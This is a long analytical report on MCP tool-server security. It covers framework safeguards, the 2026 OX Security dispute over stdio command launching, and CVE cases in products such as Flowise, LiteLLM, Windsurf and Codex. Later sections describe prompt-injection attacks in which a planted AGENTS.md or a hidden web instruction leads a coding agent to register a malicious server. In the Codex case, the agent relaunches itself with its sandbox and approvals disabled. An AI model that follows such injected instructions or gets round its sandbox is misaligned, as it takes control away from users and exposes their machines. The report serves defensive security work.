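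The flag's biggest weakness is probably that developers can copy it without thinking. Every documented example of `from_mcp` sets it to `True`, because the call would otherwise fail. Anyone who pastes an example therefore declares trust in the server, perhaps without reading the declaration. A developer who leaves the flag out gets an error, and the quickest fix is to add it. Because only one value works, developers will tend to include the flag out of habit, which makes its presence in the code poor evidence that anyone thought about the server.

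The flag still has some use, because some developers will stop at the word "trust" and look the server up, which nothing in `MCPClient` prompts them to do. But it is better to think of the flag as a record of the developer's decision, since it isn't a good way to make that decision.

### CrewAI's advice

CrewAI relies on written guidance. Its *MCP Security Considerations* tells developers to connect only to servers they fully trust, and lists questions to answer first: who operates the server, and whether it is a reputable service or one they control; which tools it exposes, and whether someone could misuse them if the server were malicious or compromised; and what data it accesses or processes.

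The same CrewAI guidance warns that a malicious server can compromise an agent through tool poisoning as soon as the agent connects and lists the server's tools, even if it never uses any of them.

This makes the second question awkward, because the obvious way to find out which tools a server exposes is to connect and list them, which is the step CrewAI warns about. A developer can instead fetch the list with a short script that involves no model and read it as plain text, since the descriptions can only mislead a model that reads them. If the server is local, the script should run in a sandbox, because fetching the list means running the server's program. CrewAI's only advice on poisoned descriptions is to use extreme caution with untrusted servers.

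smolagents happens to have a function that shows another approach. `Tool.from_space` turns a Space, a small application that someone runs on the Hub, into a tool, and the developer has to write the tool's name and description. The Space's owner can't plant instructions in text that the developer wrote, although the results still come from the Space.

Much of CrewAI's other advice is for people who build servers, and application developers can do little with it. One example is the "confused deputy" problem, which can arise when a tool server passes requests on to an online calendar using the same identity for every client. When a user approves the connection once, the browser stores a cookie recording that consent. If an attacker then sends the user a link that starts a new login, the calendar service finds the cookie and may skip the consent page, and the tool server may be tricked into passing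 the resulting authorisation code to the attacker. The server's builder can prevent this by asking for consent separately for each client. An application developer can only be wary of unexpected login requests and overly broad permissions.

CrewAI also advises server builders to switch risky features off by default, or to require an explicit opt-in with a clear warning. This is good advice for frameworks too. In CrewAI's own library, it would mean requiring a deliberate step before the first connection to a new server, but the guidance describes no such step. The guidance is also only documentation, so a developer can connect to a server without reading it or answering its questions.

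CrewAI does let a developer add code that runs before each tool call. A commenter in the Hugging Face forum thread *RelayShield Agentic Attack Surface* explains that these `before_tool_call` hooks can inspect an action and block it. The commenter was replying to someone who had published security checks as smolagents tools. The model chooses whether to call those tools, so an agent influenced by an injected instruction may never run the checks. A hook runs regardless of what the model chooses, but too late to keep a poisoned tool description out of the model's context.

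### LangChain refuses ambiguous addresses

LangChain has built one precaution into its code. Its current class for MCP servers, `MCPAdapter`, is in beta and accepts several kinds of target, including a web address passed as a string and a local script passed as a `Path`, Python's type for file locations. The adapter rejects any string that does not look like a web address.

LangChain explains this by noting that FastMCP, the underlying library, checks whether a string names a file before checking whether it is a web address. If the string names an existing Python or JavaScript file, FastMCP would run that file. LangChain adds that targets from a configuration file or a model most often arrive as strings.

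Suppose the scheduling assistant lets the model fill in a calendar server's address. An injected instruction could get the model to give the name of a script that the assistant has just downloaded. LangChain's check makes the program raise an error instead of running the script. This protects developers who have never heard of the problem, and they can't switch it off by pasting in example code. It is a small piece of enforcement, but I would not expect a written warning to work as well, since few people would guess that an address could start a program.

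The check covers only strings, and it does not restrict which web address the developer chooses. `MCPAdapter` also accepts a dictionary describing several servers. An entry in that dictionary can contain a command, as in LangChain's migration example, and the adapter will run it. A program that accepts such a dictionary from a user or a model can therefore still be made to run a command they supply, a problem at the centre of the 2026 dispute over local servers. In the older client, which LangChain still documented in May 2026, each entry named its connection type, so a reviewer could find local programs by searching for `stdio`. The new adapter infers the type from the rest of the entry, so reviewers can no longer rely on that search.

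Once the developer has passed the tools to an agent, the model chooses one and LangChain runs it. To make calls wait for human review, the developer adds middleware, which is code that runs between the model's choice and the tool call. LangChain's example pauses calls to any tool that the server has labelled destructive. This saves the developer from listing tools by name, but a malicious server can leave the label off. Another LangChain example checks the arguments, pausing a `delete_file` call only when it targets a protected path. This works better against a malicious server because the developer decides what counts as dangerous.

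The new adapter, `MCPAdapter`, also lets a third-party server request information from the user without the developer opting in. MCP allows these requests in the middle of a tool call and calls them elicitation. Developers previously had to register a function to handle them. `MCPAdapter` now declares support automatically and pauses the run until the application supplies an answer, though the user can decline.

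### Approval tied to a server's definition

LangChain is far stricter in Deep Agents Code, a finished coding agent that people run on their own machines. It reads servers from a project's `.mcp.json` file, which the Claude Agent SDK also loads by default. According to LangChain's *MCP tools*, Deep Agents Code does not activate these servers until the user approves them. At startup it shows each local command and remote address, and the user can allow the servers once or save the approval for later sessions.

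A saved approval applies to one project, one server name and one fingerprint, a short code computed from the server's whole definition. If anyone changes the command, the address or another setting, the fingerprint no longer matches and the agent asks for approval again. By contrast, smolagents' flag stays `True` even if the developer swaps in a different server. The fingerprint does not cover the server's own code, so if the definition runs the latest version of a package, the package can change without the agent asking again.

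Remote servers need approval too. A server definition can include a placeholder such as `${API_KEY}` in the headers of a web request, and the agent fills it in from the user's environment. A stranger who writes a project's `.mcp.json` could use this to have the agent send the user's keys to the stranger's server as soon as it connects.

Deep Agents Code skips unapproved project servers when nobody is present to approve them. Users can override this for one run with the flag `--trust-project-mcp`, or approve servers by name through an environment variable whose name contains the word `DANGEROUSLY`. The variable accepts any server with the right name, even if its command has changed. It replaced a variable with a milder name, which newer versions of LangChain's tool ignore, so anyone who relied on the old one now has to type the warning word. People can copy the word without thinking, as they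 can with smolagents' flag, but it does describe the risk.

Deep Agents Code can also filter each server's tools with either a list of tools to keep or a list of tools to drop. It rejects an empty list when it loads the file, which is a sensible precaution given the developer's report that an empty list of exempt tools switched off all approvals in OpenAI's API.

A reasonable explanation for the contrast with LangChain's library is that a developer who writes a server list in code at least knows the list exists, whereas someone who opens a downloaded project may not know that it contains one. Consistent with this, Deep Agents Code always trusts the servers in the user's personal configuration file. But a developer can also use LangChain's library to build a product that loads other people's lists. The library supplies none of these checks, so the developer has to write them.

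### Google's and Microsoft's optional filters

Google's ADK connects to whatever server the developer describes and wraps every tool it finds, according to Google's *ADK for TypeScript*. An optional filter narrows the selection. The checklist in Google's guide *Model Context Protocol tools* includes always supplying this filter. The Python, TypeScript and Go versions of the guide's file-server example use it to limit the agent to listing directories and reading files. The Java version has no filter, so the agent gets every tool on the server. The Google Maps example and the code directly below the checklist also omit the filter.

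In production, that last piece of code takes the server's address from an environment variable, `REMOTE_MCP_URL`. This is a normal way to configure software, but it lets whoever controls the deployment settings choose the server, and a reviewer can't tell from the code which one it is. The server list would otherwise be easy to find, because Google requires production agents to define their MCP toolset in a file named `agent.py`.

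ADK's call confirmation is experimental, and the developer turns it on for each tool separately. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* illustrates it with a function that reimburses expenses and asks for confirmation above 1,000 dollars. The examples all use functions that the developer wrote. In TypeScript, the developer has to put the confirmation inside the tool's own code, so a third party's tool has to be wrapped in another function. The feature also doesn't work with two of ADK's services for storing sessions, including the one that uses a database, so it suits quick approvals better than ones that may take hours.

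Microsoft's Agent Framework likewise takes a command or an address and, by default, gives the agent all of the server's tools. codehalwell's *Microsoft Agent Framework (Python)*, an unofficial guide checked against version 1.2.2 of the core package, describes an `allowed_tools` filter and an `approval_mode` setting. If the developer omits `approval_mode`, calls usually run without approval. The developer can instead list tools that always need approval and tools that never do. A tool on both lists needs approval. A tool on neither list falls back to the default, so a tool the server adds later will usually run without approval.

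According to the unofficial guide, the setting for approving individual tools works only when the developer's own program connects to the server. But *Human-in-the-loop with function approvals in Microsoft Agent Framework* shows the same setting on a hosted server, where the model provider makes the connection. The two sources may describe different versions, so a developer who depends on the setting should test it with a harmless tool first.

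Microsoft's *Using MCP tools with Agents* states that Microsoft has not tested or verified the third-party remote servers that developers may connect to, and that it accepts no responsibility for their use. The document gives much the same advice as OpenAI's, and adds that developers should keep track of every server an application uses. The disclaimer concerns remote servers, but the first code sample below it starts a local GitHub server with the same kind of unversioned `npx -y` command as OpenAI's samples.

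## The 2026 dispute over how MCP launches local servers

Most of the SDKs and frameworks described so far can start a local tool server from a command in the developer's configuration. In April 2026 OX Security, which sells application security software, called this launch step a critical vulnerability in MCP itself. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* blames the protocol's official SDKs, which will start any program named in a configuration. Anthropic and several other companies had already replied that the software was working as intended. Both sides agree on what the code does but disagree about who has to keep a hostile command from reaching it.

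### The program runs before the host can check it

Under Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the host's MCP client launches a local server as a subprocess, meaning a program that another program starts and controls. For the web reader in the scheduling assistant, a launch goes like this:

1. The host reads the server's entry, which holds a command (`uvx`) and its arguments (`web-reader`).
2. The SDK has the operating system run that command. From then on the program can do whatever the host's user account can do, unless the host has put it in a sandbox.
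3. The client sends its first message. A client that supports both old and new versions of the protocol should begin with `server/discover`, which asks which versions the server supports.
4. If a valid answer comes back, the two can start work. If the program returns an unfamiliar error or stays silent, the client assumes that it has started an older server and tries the older greeting, `initialize`.

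A program that deletes files or copies a key can finish during step 2, before the client has sent anything. The client will eventually report that it could not connect, and a developer who reads the error may assume nothing ran.

An SDK has to start a local server before it can exchange messages with it. A host could check the command first, for instance by comparing it with a list or showing it to a person, but the stdio chapter requires neither. Its rules cover the messages (a server must write only valid MCP to its standard output, for example) and don't restrict which command the host runs. The chapter also says a client should restart a server that exits unexpectedly, which could cause a harmful command to run again.

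### Who supplies the command

The Python SDK describes a local server with an object named `StdioServerParameters`. A developer can fill it in two ways:

```python
# The developer wrote the command
StdioServerParameters(command="uvx", args=["web-reader"])

# Whoever filled in the form wrote the command
StdioServerParameters(command=form["command"], args=form["args"])
```

The first line fixes the command, so nobody can change it without changing the developer's code. The second lets a visitor supply the command, and one who enters `rm` and `-rf /` makes the application try to delete every file it can reach. A hostile command could also come from a configuration file in a downloaded project, or from a model that has read an injected instruction. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* presents starting a known server with a fixed command as the intended use, and running a user-supplied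 command as bad practice.

That makes the finding narrower than its headline, as Smimite also points out in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* instead tells security teams that any agent using stdio is exposed. That would include the scheduling assistant, although both its servers are fixed in its code and an attacker has no field to type a command into. The assistant could still download a malicious version of the web reader, but then the developer has chosen a bad server, and checking who wrote the command would not catch it.

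### From one research tool to the official SDKs

OX's work began in November 2025. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that the researchers were examining GPT Researcher, which let users configure their own stdio server. Any operating system command a user entered ran on the machine, even if it failed to start a server. The researchers first suspected LangChain's adapter, the library GPT Researcher used to connect to MCP. But the adapter passed the command on unchanged, and they traced the behaviour to the official SDK underneath.

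OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog summary of the full research. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation the month before, but OX still treated Anthropic as responsible for the SDKs. Nine days after the first contact, the project's security policy was updated to recommend using stdio adapters with caution. The researchers told VentureBeat that the change "didn't fix anything".

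Over the following months, OX also reported the problem to individual projects. It told Anthropic that it intended to publish and, by OX's account, Anthropic did not object. OX published the research on 15 April 2026.

### What the figures measure

The coverage repeated a handful of large numbers, which rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Figure | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 disclosures | Count | Reports that OX made to vendors and projects |
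| More than 10 CVEs | Count | Entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities |
| Six production platforms | Count | Live services on which OX ran commands |
| More than 7,000 public servers | Count | Results of an internet scan |
| Up to 200,000 instances | Estimate | Extrapolation from the scan |
| More than 150 million downloads | Sum of counts | Download figures for software packages |

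The vulnerability count is reliable, apart from a clerical error in April, when OX Security published a ten-row table that printed one CVE number twice. OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* corrects this and now lists twelve numbers. All twelve belong to products that use MCP, and none to the SDK itself. They are good evidence that product developers made a mistake, but they can't settle whether the SDK has a flaw, which is what the two sides disagree about.

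The estimate of 200,000 is much weaker. flyingpenguin says the scan found 7,374 machines through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, so OX assumed about 27 vulnerable instances for every one it found. A stdio server has no network address of its own, so a scan can only find applications that are able to launch one. Whether a stranger can get a command into such an application depends on how its owner set it up. OX wrote "up to" 200,000, but VentureBeat's article explains that the number was extrapolated and later says OX documented 200,000 servers.

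The downloads are real, but they don't measure exposure. In flyingpenguin's breakdown, 73 million are for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM (a product that routes requests to different models) and 22 million for FastMCP, a popular library for building servers and clients. FastMCP depends on the official SDK, so one installation may well count twice. Many people who downloaded these packages will also never have launched a server from somebody else's input. The total better indicates how far a change to the SDK would spread.

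### How the vendors replied

Anthropic's only public word on the matter is "expected", according to VentureBeat, which asked for comment and got none. OX says Anthropic called the launch behaviour a secure default and said developers were responsible for cleaning up untrusted input. A reply to OX printed by flyingpenguin includes the words "we believe that this design does represent a secure default", which supports the first part of OX's account. The part about developers' responsibility is OX's wording.

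ITPro quotes another statement in which Anthropic rejects OX's report because the user has to approve "the file change" first. The SDK has no such approval step. The statement makes more sense as an answer about Claude Code, which OX had also reported and which asks the user before it edits a configuration file. Readers who take it as a defence of the SDK will wrongly think that a user can always refuse.

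LangChain and FastMCP responded much as Anthropic did. According to flyingpenguin, LangChain said the application's author is responsible for validating untrusted input, and FastMCP pointed out that the specification provides for starting a subprocess. Google called the behaviour of its coding agent, Gemini CLI, a known issue and planned no fix in the near term. Cursor replied that a user must accept any edit to its server list.

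Microsoft's position is less clear. In its advisory, OX lists GitHub Copilot, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, among the products whose makers rejected its findings. But the advisory summarises the vendors' reasons as a group and includes no separate reply from Microsoft. Some vendors said that their product exists to let users run code, and others that they only supply the transport layer. A few relied on running the command in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox keeps an attacker away from other users' data, though the attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise other traffic.

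The five organisations' answers are less alike, and less independent, than flyingpenguin assumes. The blog takes their agreement as a sign that nobody was thinking hard about threats. But LangChain's adapter and FastMCP both build on the official SDK, so it's no surprise that their maintainers agree with the SDK's maintainers about what a transport should do. Cursor's answer relies on the user consenting by seeing the change and clicking, which fails if the user can't tell that accepting an edit will start a program. Both flyingpenguin and OX have an interest in the problem being large, because the blog's author built a security gateway that competes on this point and OX sells detection for it.

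### The maintainers' trust model

The maintainers explain their reasoning in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. A client and a local server may run with the same rights on the same machine, and the SDK does not defend either against the other. In their view, a malicious server can run whatever code it likes as soon as the host starts it, and a malicious client fully controls the program it started. The maintainers treat a report as an ordinary bug if the only harm is that one can crash or hang the other. They accept it as a security report if the faulty code is also reachable over a remote connection, or if a program escapes from a sandbox. They add that the stdio transport is not itself a sandbox, and that whoever runs local servers with reduced rights has to enforce the limits.

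This reasoning is sound, though limited. It would be odd to expect an SDK to protect the host from a program with the same powers as the host.

OX's cases, however, involve a third party, an attacker who gets a legitimate application to start a program of the attacker's choosing. The passage on trust covers the client and the server, which exist only after the launch. It leaves open whether the SDK should help the application refuse the attacker's command.

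VentureBeat argues on Anthropic's behalf that anyone who can write to the configuration already has permission to run commands on that machine, so running a command from the configuration is intended behaviour. The premise is usually true on a laptop, where someone who edits their own server list could also run the same command in a terminal.

It stops being true when an application accepts the configuration from people who have no other access to the machine. A visitor to a hosted agent builder may be allowed to name a server but not to run programs on the company's computers. The application's developer has unintentionally given anyone with the first permission the second as well. All of OX's attacks through web interfaces work this way, as do those in which an injected instruction gets a coding agent to edit its own server list.

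### Starting a program is the point of the transport

The maintainers' best argument is that a stdio client is useless if it can't start programs. Package installers are a fair comparison, since they also run code from whichever author the developer names. If a company let visitors to its website choose packages to install on its servers, most people would blame the website. Command injection normally means that an attacker gets a program to run part of its input as a command when that input was meant to be data, such as a file name. The SDK's `command` field is meant to hold a command, so the injection happens in the application that put a stranger's text there.

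Restricting which commands the SDK can start may also leave it open to attack. If it allowed only `python`, for example, an attacker could still use `python` to run a harmful script.

Still, many developers made the same mistake. Besides the twelve CVEs, OX lists five that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, so the evidence for the pattern does not come only from OX. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) adds that few developers had tried to filter commands, and that OX got past the filters of those who had. Carter Rees, a machine learning executive interviewed by VentureBeat, argues that a failure repeated across so many independent products is no longer a developer's mistake. That may overstate the case, because OX was looking for this flaw and does not give a failure rate for the products it examined. Without that rate, we can't tell whether most developers make the mistake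 or only a careless minority.

MCP's documentation probably contributed to the problem. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), the chapter in force when OX made its report, recommends that clients support stdio "whenever possible". A team building a hosted product could read that as a reason to accept local servers from its users, although that is where accepting them does the most harm. The same chapter states plainly that the client launches the server as a subprocess, and a field called `command` is a fairly strong hint. But the SDK raises no warning, and the code for a safe use looks almost identical to the code for a dangerous one.

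The maintainers seem right that the SDK has no bug in the usual sense, but "secure default" still seems the wrong name for how it behaves. By default, it runs any command it is given, with all of the host's permissions and without asking for approval. Developers who know about the danger can use the SDK safely, but the default doesn't protect those who are unaware of it.

### OX's four proposals

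OX asked for changes that would protect developers who had never thought about the problem. flyingpenguin lists four, all of which Anthropic declined: launching servers only from declared manifests, an allowlist of commands, a mandatory flag for dangerous use, and verification by marketplaces.

The flag would be the easiest change to make. In OX's example, the developer would have to write `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True` before the SDK would start a server. OX wanted this only for configurations with dynamic arguments, those the developer didn't fix in advance. But the SDK receives the same kind of text string in either case and can't determine where it came from. (OX's own sample puts the flag on a command that the developer did fix.) The SDK would therefore have to require the flag for every local server, and developers would soon paste it in without reading it, as they probably do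 with smolagents' `trust_remote_code=True`. A tool that reads the application's source code can do better because it can trace whether a form field ends up in the command. OX now sells a check of that kind.

OX's own tests exposed a bigger problem with the allowlist. Two of the products it examined already had one, and both permitted `npx` because so many servers start that way. But `npx` has an option, `-c`, that runs any command. flyingpenguin takes this as proof that developers can't carry the responsibility. It is equally strong evidence against putting a similar list in the SDK, which could hardly ban `npx` when OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Microsoft's samples all rely on it. CSO Online describes an even weaker version that would block `bash`, `curl`, `rm` and other risky programs and presumably let everything else run, which would make it a blocklist. To be of much use, a list would have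 to match the whole command, including its arguments.

A manifest comes close to that. It is a file that declares in advance how a particular server starts, and the SDK would launch only what a manifest declares. In a simpler form that OX also suggested, the developer lists the permitted commands and the user picks one. This solves the problem of the web form because the user's text only selects a command from the list. Any developer could build it today in a few lines of code. However, users could no longer add a local server that the developer hasn't heard of, and some products exist to let them do that. If such a product accepted uploaded manifests instead, an attacker would upload a malicious one.

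OX's fourth proposal addresses this by having marketplaces require manifests signed by developers with verified identities. Nine of the eleven marketplaces OX tested had accepted a harmless imitation of a malicious server. A signature shows who published a program, which helps after an attack, but a verified publisher can still ship harmful code.

A change in the official SDKs would protect a project built on them only once that project updates, so OX overstates when it says that one change would instantly protect them all. A mandatory change would also break programs that build their commands legitimately, and flyingpenguin counts more than 32,000 code repositories that depend on this software. The breakage is a reason for caution, but it need not rule out the change, since Hugging Face accepted similar breakage for smolagents' trust flag.

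### What has changed since

According to VentureBeat, neither the protocol nor the official SDKs had gained any of these controls by 1 May 2026, and the only change was the cautionary line in the security policy. Rees, who otherwise sides with OX, calls that line "a meaningful step". It has some value for developers who read security policies, but those who most need the warning probably don't read them.

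The revision of 28 July did not change the launch step. The client still starts the server first, and no rule limits which command it may run. In a small change, Model Context Protocol (2026) omits the advice to support stdio whenever possible that used to appear directly below the list of standard transports. The maintainers of an SDK could add their own check, since nothing in the stdio chapter forbids it.

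The firmest rules on launching local servers are still those for one-click installation in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. The client must show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous, and wait for explicit approval. It should also highlight suspicious patterns such as `sudo` or `rm -rf` and run the server in a sandbox with few privileges. The guidance for the previous version of the protocol, Model Context Protocol (2025), contains the same rules.

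These rules suit a desktop program, where the person who reads the dialog owns the machine. They would not protect a hosted product, because an attacker who typed a command would also be the person approving it. For applications in which a separate proxy service starts the local servers, the maintainers recommend sandboxing, logging every launch, and requiring extra authorisation for potentially dangerous commands. Those measures would also help a hosted product, but they are only recommendations, and the maintainers state in the same passage that the stdio transport "is not inherently vulnerable".

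According to Model Context Protocol, the scope of its Security Interest Group includes how to verify that a server is genuine before a client sends it any work, with signed statements as one method. That could help a host tell the real web reader from the look-alike. It would help less against a hostile command such as `rm`, which is a genuine program, so the host would still need a rule against launching it.

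## Products that let users or agents edit the server list

A developer who writes a server's start command into the source code knows where it came from, but many products get their server lists in other ways. A hosted agent builder may let users add servers on a settings page, a coding agent may load a list from whatever project folder the user opens, and some coding agents can edit their own lists. The SDK runs whatever command it receives, so the product's developer has to keep strangers' commands out. In 2026 security researchers found several well-known products that failed to do this, usually because the developer had misjudged who could write to the list.

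### Letta restricted the form but not the request

Letta is a hosted platform for building agents that keep a memory between conversations. Logged-in users can add MCP servers, but the web page for this offers only remote connections. This restriction is sensible because a local server would run on Letta's own machines.

But only the page enforced the restriction. Researchers at OX Security read Letta's source code and found that the backend also accepted local servers. They intercepted the request that the browser sends when a user clicks "Test connection" and replaced the remote server in it with a local one. Letta's production servers then ran a command the researchers had chosen.

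Letta's developers presumably assumed that users could send only what the page offered. This is an old mistake in web development and isn't specific to agents, but here the unchecked field could specify a program to run. The backend has to reject local servers itself. OX Security does not report whether Letta made that change.

The researchers also did not have to save the server, because testing a local connection starts the program. A check that ran only when a user added a server to the list would therefore have come too late.

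### LangFlow gave every visitor a session

LangFlow is an open-source tool, owned by IBM, for building agents and automated workflows. It offers local servers in its settings, which does little harm when LangFlow runs on the user's own computer, as its developers intended.

LangFlow also logs that user in automatically. According to OX Security, anyone who can reach a LangFlow installation can request a session token from a public address and use it to add a server. Normally only the owner can reach an installation on a laptop, but any stranger can reach one that is open to the internet. The researchers found more than 915 such open installations through the search engine Shodan, though some of their owners may have turned the automatic login off. Still, the developers were clearly wrong in many cases about where people would run LangFlow.

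OX Security reported the problem on 11 January 2026 and tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers, who acknowledged it on 18 March. IBM's later security bulletin, *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features*, lists weaknesses in how the product validates server commands, authenticates users and checks their permissions.

LangFlow kept a list of environment variables to block because they can make a harmless program run extra code. The security company Rapid7 records that the list missed three such variables in versions up to 1.10.1, so an attacker could still run code without logging in.

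### Flowise allowed programs that run other programs

Flowise, a drag-and-drop builder for language model applications, let users add local servers. To reduce the danger, it already accepted only certain launch programs and removed special characters from the input when OX Security tested it. The developers had assumed that a program known for starting MCP servers would start only MCP servers. OX Security bypassed the filter in one step using the `npx` option that runs any command.

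Blocking that option would not have solved the problem. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* explains that the permitted launchers exist to download and run packages, and that anyone, including an attacker, can publish one. A user who named the attacker's package would be using the feature as Flowise intended. Filtering entries by their form would not exclude a malicious server, because its entry has the same form as a good server's.

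Obsidian Security found that an attacker without an account on the victim's installation could add a server entry by getting a user to import a shared workflow that contained it. Flowise's permission checks would apply to the legitimate user who imported the workflow, although a stranger had written the entry.

Obsidian Security recommended that Flowise isolate local servers from the rest of the machine or switch them off by default. Flowise added more validation instead, and needed several attempts:

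- Version 3.1.0 fixed the flaw that both companies had reported. GitLab lists its severity as 9.9 out of 10.
- Version 3.1.2 closed three more ways round the restrictions, which GitLab's *GHSA-m99r-2hxc-cp3q* (2026) describes in an entry from May.
- Version 3.1.3 closed another. Flowise had blocked the option that lets a launcher install a package without asking, but a user could turn on the same behaviour through an environment variable, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-69263* (2026), an August notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

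Flowise Cloud, the company's hosted version, was safe throughout because it has local servers switched off. This is good evidence for Obsidian Security's advice. A local program's behaviour depends on its command, arguments and environment variables, and Flowise and LangFlow both overlooked something in the environment variables. A developer who filters launch settings has to anticipate every dangerous combination, including any that a future version of the launcher introduces.

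### How LiteLLM and LangBot repaired the same flaw

LiteLLM, the product for routing requests to different models, let users add a local server by submitting a configuration, and ran the command on its own machine without checking it. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*, describe the repair. They run LiteLLM as its chief executive and chief technology officer, and they made four changes:

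1. LiteLLM now starts local servers only with one of seven programs, among them `npx`, `python` and `docker`. Whoever deploys it can add others.
2. It rejects any other program as soon as a request to create or update a server arrives.
3. It checks the program again just before launch. This catches entries that somebody saved before the upgrade, which the check on incoming requests would miss.
4. Only administrators can now use the two functions that test a server before anyone saves it.

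The list of seven programs probably adds the least protection. It has the same weakness as Flowise's list, so an administrator, or anyone who steals an administrator's key, could still start almost anything.

The restriction on testing matters much more. Rapid7 (2026) explains that before the repair, the test functions accepted any valid LiteLLM key without checking the holder's role, so even users with few privileges could run commands on the machine. Exploiting the flaw did require a key, as Dholakia and Jaffer stress, but a company may give one to every employee who needs to use a model, and few of them should be able to run programs on the server that handles everyone's requests. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* reports that attackers have since used the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 June 2026,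 according to tech-for-dev.

LangBot, a platform for running chatbots, had a similar flaw, which its developers fixed by isolating the server rather than trying to judge the command. Since version 4.10.0, LangBot has started local servers only inside a sandbox, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54449*. If the sandbox is missing or switched off, LangBot refuses to start the server. This matters because falling back to an ordinary launch would leave badly configured machines unprotected, and those are the machines that most need protection. The sandbox can't stop a malicious server from misusing a token that the user gives it or from misleading the model with its tool descriptions.

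### Lists that arrive with a project

Coding agents often load servers from a project's settings, as the Claude Agent SDK does from `.mcp.json`. This gives everyone on a team the same servers, but it also lets strangers propose servers to anyone who downloads their project.

Agents usually ask whether the user trusts a new folder. Datadog Security Labs found that once the user accepted the folder, version 0.143.0 of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, started the local servers in the project's settings before the user had typed anything. Codex asked for a second decision about hooks, which are commands that a project can set to run at certain moments, but it did not extend this command-by-command review to local servers, which are also commands. According to the security company Penligent, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code requires verification for new MCP servers as well as for new projects.

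Asking the user about the whole folder is a poor way to authorise a server. Someone who has downloaded a project wants to work on it and will probably say yes, perhaps thinking only of the source code. The question also comes before they have had much chance to read anything.

Attackers already distribute projects of this kind. Google Cloud describes a settings file in a project that looked like a coding challenge. When a user opens the folder in an editor, the file leads them to download and run hidden code. Google linked the file to a known group of attackers. The file defined an editor task rather than a tool server, but it likewise took effect because someone opened the folder containing it.

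### Windsurf edited its own server list

Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps its server list in a file on the user's machine. The agent could write to that file, so a user could ask for a new server in plain language instead of editing the file by hand. The design assumed that the agent's edits reflected what the user wanted, which is an unsafe assumption once the agent reads text from an untrusted source.

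In OX Security's attack, the user visited a website and copied a prompt that looked useful. When Windsurf contacted the site, the site returned a different version of the page with a hidden instruction to add a local server, so reading the page carefully would not have protected the user. Windsurf then changed its server list without showing the user what the change was, and started the new server at once.

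NVD's *CVE-2026-30615 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that the command runs automatically in version 1.9544.26. GCVE (2026), a second vulnerability database, adds that the malicious entry can remain in the configuration afterwards. OX Security does not mention a fix.

Windsurf let the agent add an entry to the server list and started the new server without a person's approval. A developer could easily have separated these decisions by letting the agent write the entry but requiring a person to review and approve it before the host started the server. The injection would then have added a strange line to a settings file and triggered an approval prompt. Some users would have approved the server, but the attack could not have proceeded without their approval.

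### A planted file and Codex's machine-wide settings

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a similar attack outside the laboratory. A coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install a package known to be malicious, and Forever Security's software blocked the package before it ran. Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, the company's researchers, traced the instruction to a text file named `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder. Developers put files with this name in their projects to instruct coding agents, and Codex reads them when it starts. Nobody knows how the file got into Downloads, but the researchers showed that a web page can save such a file there without a click.

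The planted AGENTS.md file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but near the end it contained instructions for the agent to register a new tool server in Codex's machine-wide settings, rather than in the settings for a single project. The server's start command installed a package. According to the German trade site KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), every later Codex session then loads the server, whatever the project. Deleting the planted file does not remove the server.

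When Weizman and Samet ran the attack in an isolated virtual machine, it worked in more than 90% of attempts. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, points out that most of these attempts used a harmless program that opens a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package only once. This hardly weakens the result, because the test was whether Codex would follow the instructions, and it did so before either program ran. The rate is weaker evidence of how often people fall victim. About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but each customer is a company, which may be counted even if only one employee does this. Forever Security also sells protection against such attacks.

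Codex has a trust check, but it did not help here. The anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) explains that Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a folder it trusts, and that Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Trusting a folder this way is reasonable for a project, where mostly the user and their colleagues change the files. But any website can add files to Downloads, including after the user has trusted the folder.

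The sandbox did not stop the attack either, because Codex could launch itself without restrictions. When the sandbox blocked network access, Codex started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and all approval requests switched off, and that copy installed the package. David reports that the planted file contained instructions to do this, while KIberblick quotes Forever Security as calling the setting "a flag the model wrote itself". Both accounts can be true, since the model could have written the flag by following the file's instructions.

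Forever Security concludes that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. This is fair about reading the file, but the attack also needed Codex to change its machine-wide server list and then start the new server without asking anyone. OpenAI could prevent either step and still let Codex read instruction files.

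The anoni.net community had found no public response from OpenAI by 2 November 2026. OpenAI does advise people to start agents in a project's own folder, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), a report by the editors of VPNLab.io. An earlier case hints at how OpenAI might respond. In April 2026, NVIDIA showed that a malicious software library could write an `AGENTS.md` and so control what Codex did. According to daily.dev's summary, OpenAI concluded that this was not much riskier than any other compromised library. That was a reasonable answer to NVIDIA, because an attacker whose library is running already has code on the machine. But the attacker in Forever Security's case starts with only a text file, which Codex turns into a running program.

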